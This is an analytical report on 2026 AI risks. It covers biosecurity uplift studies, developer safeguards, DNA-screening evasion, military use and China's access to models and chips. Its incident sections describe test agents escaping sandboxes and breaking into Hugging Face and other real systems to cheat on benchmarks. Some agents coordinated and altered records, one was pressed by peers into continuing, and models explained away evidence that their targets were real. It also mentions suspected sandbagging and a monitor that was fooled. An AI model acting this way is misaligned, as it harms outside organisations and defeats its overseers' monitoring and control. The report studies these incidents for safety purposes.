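The table shows these results alongside novices' scores on two of the computer-based tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons.

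| Measure | Without a model | With a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, average score | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.43 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, average score | 10.4% | 41.3% | 3.97 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory, success rate | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks, success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The two studies used different people and conditions, so their ratios are only roughly comparable, but the drop from on-screen tasks to laboratory work is too large for those differences alone to explain.

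Models may have helped people in the trial. Model users got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large average uplift from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely. A moderate one is entirely possible, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

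Before the results were known, specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12 per cent of beginners would complete the core tasks without a model and 27 per cent with one. They overestimated how well beginners would do, and especially how much the models would help.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

Sceptics have long argued that information is the easy part of making a biological weapon. Much of the relevant science has been in libraries for decades, and very few people have turned it into a weapon. Sceptics see the main obstacles as materials, equipment and tacit skill, the feel for a technique that people get from practice and from watching others. Several of Active Site's findings support this view. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Heavy users of the models were no better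 at growing cells than light users.

Other findings from the same trial don't fit the argument well. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill. Completion rates were lowest, relative to expectations, for assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants in that task lacked correct information, which a better model could supply.

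Newer models are better at related work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five different targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose the candidates. Designing a protein differs from assembling DNA, so these tests don't prove that beginners would now succeed where they failed in 2025, but they do make the 2025 result a poor guide to what beginners could do today.

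The sceptics have a stronger case about what the trial left out. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project. Someone working alone would have to do all of that and then turn a virus into a weapon. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, so they seem to have expected the other obstacles to prevent much of the effect.

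GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people behind the trial, proposes new trials every six months, because a rigorous study takes far longer than the time between commercial releases. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### Help for trained scientists

The argument about tacit skill applies much less to people who already work in laboratories. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain active offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. These programmes have staff, equipment and materials, and a model could save them time or fill gaps in their expertise.

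The evidence comes mainly from exercises with experts. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic's system card for them, released in November 2026, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding research scenarios. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

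The reports were still poor plans. None has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model exaggerated the novelty of its ideas and misjudged which technical details mattered, errors that an expert may catch but a beginner would not. The time savings are also weaker evidence than the trial's results because they rest on estimates and participants' impressions. In Active Site's trial, participants who used models considered them less useful by the end, while those without models came to consider them more useful.

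In a more open-ended exercise, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and asked them to act as an adversary at an early stage, looking for ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because two people could miss it if it isn't obvious.

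Other testers reached different conclusions about the same model. Sequitur Research, which also tests how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can run by itself, found large improvements, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and held back, but this is a guess, and uneven scores have more ordinary explanations. However, OpenAI saw more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested than it had seen in GPT-6 Astra, which makes a low score less reassuring.

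### How developers responded

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, tightened their safeguards before they had proof that their models were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, some of which block help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background make such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, as "High" for biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

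Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, which is its CB-1 threshold. It now asks the harder question of whether its models could stand in for rare experts or substantially speed up their work, which is its CB-2 threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic found the CB-2 judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models. In September it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the next version was still below CB-2, and it reached the same conclusion about version 5.2 in November.

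Outsiders mostly object to how Anthropic decides. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but could not tell what result would have changed it. In a review of the September decision, MCNAIR pointed out that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. These objections are hard to answer while the developer judges whether a model has reached a threshold from its overall impression of many results.

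OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) keeps the new models at High for biology and chemistry but puts them at the next level up, Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that is Critical in biology too, and is working through four scenarios to decide what safeguards it would need.

The most capable models often refuse to discuss biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology queries. Separate programs called classifiers checked each request and passed the blocked ones to an older model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on almost any request.

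Blocking on that scale also stops much medical research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than version 5.1 but still stops most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Research organisations can apply to use Mythos instead through the Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These controls do not restrict users of open-weight models.

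### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work no matter which AI model the customer used, but only if the supplier carries them out.

AI has already exposed a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI design tools to rewrite toxins and other dangerous proteins. They tried to change each protein's sequence while keeping its shape, which largely determines its effect. Screening software missed many of the rewritten versions because their sequences no longer closely resembled those of known threats.

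The team handled the weakness as security researchers handle a zero-day, telling the software's makers first, helping them write patches, and publishing afterwards. The patched software caught most, but not all, of the versions that seemed likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

General-purpose models can now make screening less reliable as well. SecureBio tests whether an AI agent can get around commercial screening software, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent, slightly less than its predecessor. The outside barriers that sceptics point to are therefore not fully independent of the model, because a capable enough model may help someone get past them unless the developer prevents it.

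With OpenAI's safeguards in place, the versions meant for the public refused every request in this test. An early version with only its outer filters switched off refused 2.1 per cent of requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem within four days of getting access, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters. The model's own refusals are especially important because developers switch the filters off for some approved customers.

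### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons together, and CB-1 and OpenAI's High level each cover both. The published trials concern biology, so there is less direct evidence of chemical uplift. The chemistry of the best-known agents is old, but an attacker would still have to obtain chemicals sold under government controls and handle a product that could kill its maker. Chemical agents also cannot spread from person to person as a virus can, which limits the worst case.

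For nuclear weapons, materials are an even greater obstacle. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial facilities that are difficult to hide. A model might still help a state that has such facilities solve design or engineering problems. AI companies have trouble judging on their own whether a model's answers are dangerous, because much of the knowledge needed to do so is classified.

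Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The agency began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. In August 2025 the company announced that it and the agency had developed a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors or a doctor's about radiation treatment. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests and had begun running the classifier on conversations with Claude.

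## What happens when models act outside instructions or fail in military use?

AI can cause harm that nobody intended. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations they had not been asked to attack. In the war on Iran that began in February, a strike on a school killed about 120 children, and press reports partly blamed over-reliance on AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

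Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of the computers that run its service. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

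OpenAI had been using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from everything else, and turned off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers there. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them.

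Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

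The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, which many other companies build on. The agents also used accounts on several other services and broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

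Hugging Face detected the attack within days. OpenAI took longer, even though the agents were running on its own machines. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any OpenAI data. OpenAI staff found the agents' activity after an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

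OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, before the managers in charge understood that the agents had been working together.

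The agents were only trying to pass the benchmark's tasks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating but believed that the scoring program would reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how to get it accepted. OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they expected, so the attack did not improve their scores.

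Some agents refused to take part. Another paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that follows a rule when working alone may therefore break it when other agents urge it to continue.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. A fourth case, from January, turned up in August in records that the first search had missed.

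Irregular, the outside testing company, had built all four tests. In each, Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's machine. Each time, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left that access open.

| Model | Harm outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a machine and viewed one person's details | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |
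| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Identified a real company, assumed it was a permitted target and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

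The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the three cases within two days of starting its review, but the earliest dated from April. A fourth case, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model in the January case tried eight times to quit a task that had become impossible before it looked for another way to finish.

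Other developers and testers reported similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed that one of Irregular's tests had also accidentally given OpenAI's models internet access, and Meta said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had been given internet access deliberately in that test, so a configuration mistake cannot explain its actions.

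### Security incident or engineering failure?

Hugging Face had never handled an intrusion that AI agents ran from start to finish, but it still had to contain the attack, replace stolen credentials and work out what had leaked, as it would after a human break-in. It could not have known that the agents had broken in only to pass a test. Its chief executive later said that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects criminals and hostile states to use similar groups of agents deliberately. These are reasons to treat such incidents as a security matter, whatever caused them.

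Others see ordinary engineering failures. On this view, a company ran powerful software with poor containment and no monitoring, and the remedy is to improve both. OpenAI's later tests lend this some support. When it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that many of its models write as they work, but it had not done so in the tests where the break-in happened. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

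Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It told Congress much the same in a letter and later withdrew the claim, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since conceded that the company could have handled the letter better.

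Anthropic changed its mind after closer study. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. The experiment is better evidence than the models' own statements because it tested whether the model's actions depended on its stated belief that it was in a simulation.

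The same method weakened the most reassuring part of Anthropic's first account, which was that the internal research model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real. When researchers reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models seem better, though a simulation can only partly show what a model would do to a real target.

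Tighter containment would have prevented Anthropic's four cases, because the models had been left a way out. It is a less complete solution to OpenAI's, because its agents escaped a sandbox that the company had tested. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

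OpenAI's training may have made the problem worse. In one training run, models increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools did not work, and some received rewards after succeeding this way. This is also an engineering problem, but it comes from how the developer trains the model, so a stronger sandbox would not fix it.

The Hugging Face case nearly met the definition of loss of control. OpenAI's staff began shutting the tests down the same day they understood what was happening. For most of the preceding weeks, they could have stopped the agents but did not know they needed to. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

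### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. The rating covers catastrophic harm, such as a model secretly sabotaging important work, not break-ins like those Anthropic had just disclosed.

METR reviewed the case for this rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher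 risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but let the criticism stand without removing anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A low risk rating that rests on limited capability will not last if models keep improving. For example, a model that would sabotage its developer's work if it could do so undetected poses little risk while it is too clumsy to avoid detection. If the next version is more skilful and the safeguards stay the same, the risk rises even though the model's inclinations have not changed. A rating based on strong safeguards would be more likely to hold after the next release.

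How long this margin lasts depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on far more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

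In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

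The decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release, at least temporarily, and that OpenAI was willing to accept the drawbacks of doing so. It is weaker evidence that such tests are reliable. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect the degree of misalignment in Mythos 5 that the company found in a later investigation. Anthropic cites the difficulty of designing better checks as one reason it supports a coordinated slowdown in frontier development.

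### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

Maven, a military system from the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence and helps staff find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

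The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Anthropic was by then in a wider dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Amodei's answer shows that a developer may be unable to say whether its model contributed to a disaster, which is a serious obstacle to learning from one.

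Over-reliance means people accept a system's output without checking it as carefully as the decision requires. It differs from loss of control because the system may be following its operators' instructions exactly, and they can stop it at any time. Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school. A model that reads the database correctly will recommend the wrong target. An officer with a recent photograph and time to look at it could catch the error, but one who trusts the recommendation without checking will approve the strike.

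A final human decision is therefore a good safeguard against a machine that acts by itself, but a weak one against over-reliance. Its value depends on how much time and independent information the person has. The published total of a thousand targets in 24 hours cannot show how carefully anyone checked the target in Minab. It works out to one target every 86 seconds on average, but if 50 teams shared the work, each would have about 72 minutes per target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before.

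The remedies also differ, because a stronger sandbox or closer monitoring of a model's reasoning would not correct an outdated map. Commanders can reduce over-reliance by keeping intelligence current, slowing the pace of strikes and making sure warnings reach someone with the authority to call off a strike. These are mostly decisions for armed forces rather than AI developers.

### How severe the harm has been

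The known harm from models acting outside their instructions is stolen data and credentials, some deleted records, and the cost of investigation and repair. Nobody has reported a resulting death or injury. This harm is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

The Minab strike killed more than 100 people, over twice SB 53's threshold of 50. The law still would not cover the strike unless a frontier model had materially contributed to it, which nobody has established, and even then the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Legislators wrote such laws to govern developers, so the laws largely leave out military use, where AI may already have contributed to far more deaths.

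The damage so far is a poor guide to how bad an unauthorised break-in could be. The agents that entered Hugging Face were looking for test answers, not trying to disable anything. But the access they gained could have supported a more destructive attack, so their skill is more worrying than the damage they did. Anthropic found no sign in its cases of models coordinating with one another, pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to escape oversight. In OpenAI's case, however, the agents coordinated extensively and some tried to alter records of their cheating, although Greenblatt and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

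The number of unnoticed cases is uncertain. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That suggests such events were rare at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about developers that have not searched as thoroughly. What those developers must report is a separate dispute. The METR and Redwood researchers examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI mainly between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess the full extent of the break-in or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR has since agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's cases, with access to staff and confidential records.

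Much less is public about Minab. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the error began with an old record, a recommendation from the software or a warning that somebody ignored.

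## What does rivalry with China add to the risk, and to the case against rules?

Chinese companies and agencies that obtain frontier AI capabilities can use them without the controls that American developers place on their customers. Opponents of regulation in Washington argue that rules would let China take the lead. How much both points matter depends on how far ahead the United States is and what keeps it ahead.

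China trains strong models of its own. It can catch up faster by stealing a finished model's weights, by training on an American model's answers, or by buying or renting American chips.

### Stealing weights

An intruder or a disloyal employee can steal a whole model just by copying its weights and getting the copy out of the building. The copy works as well as the original on suitable hardware, and the developer can't switch it off.

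The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat, because a larger file takes longer to steal. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Transferring a file that large over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes three and a half hours. If the developer limits outbound traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the transfer takes 144 days, and staff have far more time to notice it. Developers can also reduce the number of employees who have access to the weights.

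Theft has left much less public evidence than the other two routes. The fullest official account of Chinese copying, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes companies that extracted answers through accounts and resellers. The lack of evidence of theft offers limited reassurance, because a competent thief leaves few traces. In July, OpenAI's own agents got into its research systems before staff understood what was happening.

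Export law now barely restricts the transfer of model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export them, and a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 removed that requirement (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The change matters more for lawful transfers than for theft, because a licence requirement restrains companies that seek permission.

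### Copying through ordinary access

To distil a model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because they show a method as well as a result. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

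Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers that run large pools of accounts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

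The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

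That last judgement is hard to verify, because the number of tokens a company took does not measure how much they improved its model. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because both came out in the second half of 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. Similarly, Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Fable 5's answers could probably have affected only the last stage of K3's training.

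China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called those against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Beijing has also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The same article mentions a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data for its own Inkling.

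The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns, such as accounts that run around the clock or hit their usage limit as soon as they open. They want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find, because each sees only part of a campaign. They also suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers could quietly switch such users to a weaker model. If a developer mistook an honest customer for a copier, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

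None of this stops a company from buying records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, a practice that Tom's Hardware describes as a growing problem. A developer can rule out distillation by outsiders only by denying them access to the model.

### Buying and renting chips

Chips are the route Washington controls most directly, and in 2026 it both loosened and tightened its policy on them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. In January its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Sellers had to show that these exports would not make American customers wait longer, and could ship China at most half as many of any given chip as they shipped to US customers. Buyers had to keep unauthorised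 users from accessing the chips remotely.

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon counts as Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these normally confidential figures on 19 November.

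The licences are a poor guide to what China received. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Yet *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese university with close military ties bought some in October despite being on a US blacklist. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits, through Nvidia, to the conditions the US government planned to impose on the sales. The Commerce Department says the final conditions protected national security.

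ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, counting those they bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 879,000 H200s would have added roughly 30 per cent to that total if they had all arrived. That percentage is very uncertain, because ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within a factor of ten.

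A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import, and train a model on them over the internet. The November rule, in force since the 19th, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Holland & Knight give the limit as 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's speed. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Splitting the chips between linked sites does not avoid the limit.

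The rule had immediate effects. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC paused some deliveries to Chinese customers, because the rule also covers chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad.

Congress wants to put tighter limits into law through the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed approved adding three measures to it, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

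- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported chips are, such as location tracking.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

Congress had neither published nor passed the final text by 4 December, and some details are unsettled. Eastland describes the Blackwell ban as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, a few days earlier, described a permanent one. The tracking provision may also be weaker than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post about the March version, points out that this version allows "periodic" audits, which give a smuggler time to prepare, and gives the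 government up to a year to require any security mechanism. Nvidia's industry group had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia told some foreign cloud customers to install software that locates its chips.

### How far behind is China?

The answer depends on whether one compares hardware or models.

| Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger data centre and Colossus 2 in Tennessee | Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity | Compares two sites, not two countries |
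| Chinese and US AI capability overall | US lead of about 6.5 months | Depends on how one weighs very different tests |
| Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | Open-weight models about 4.4 months behind | Comes from an advocate of open models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, on a fixed index | 64 days behind at release | Ignores models that developers keep private |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Inner Mongolian site, one of China's largest, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch uses satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, which indicate how much heat the site can shed and so how much power its chips can draw. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which reports the comparison with the American site Colossus 2, adds that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Huawei's. Efficiency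 explains a factor of about 2.5 in the fourteenfold gap between the sites, and Colossus 2's larger scale explains the rest, a factor of nearly six.

China has the electricity to build bigger sites but lacks the chips. A shortage of fast memory limits Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

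The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. The 6.5-month figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work Heffernan summarises. The institute estimated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a 13-month lead, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. Distillation is a plausible explanation, but published research and better training methods could also account for some of the difference.

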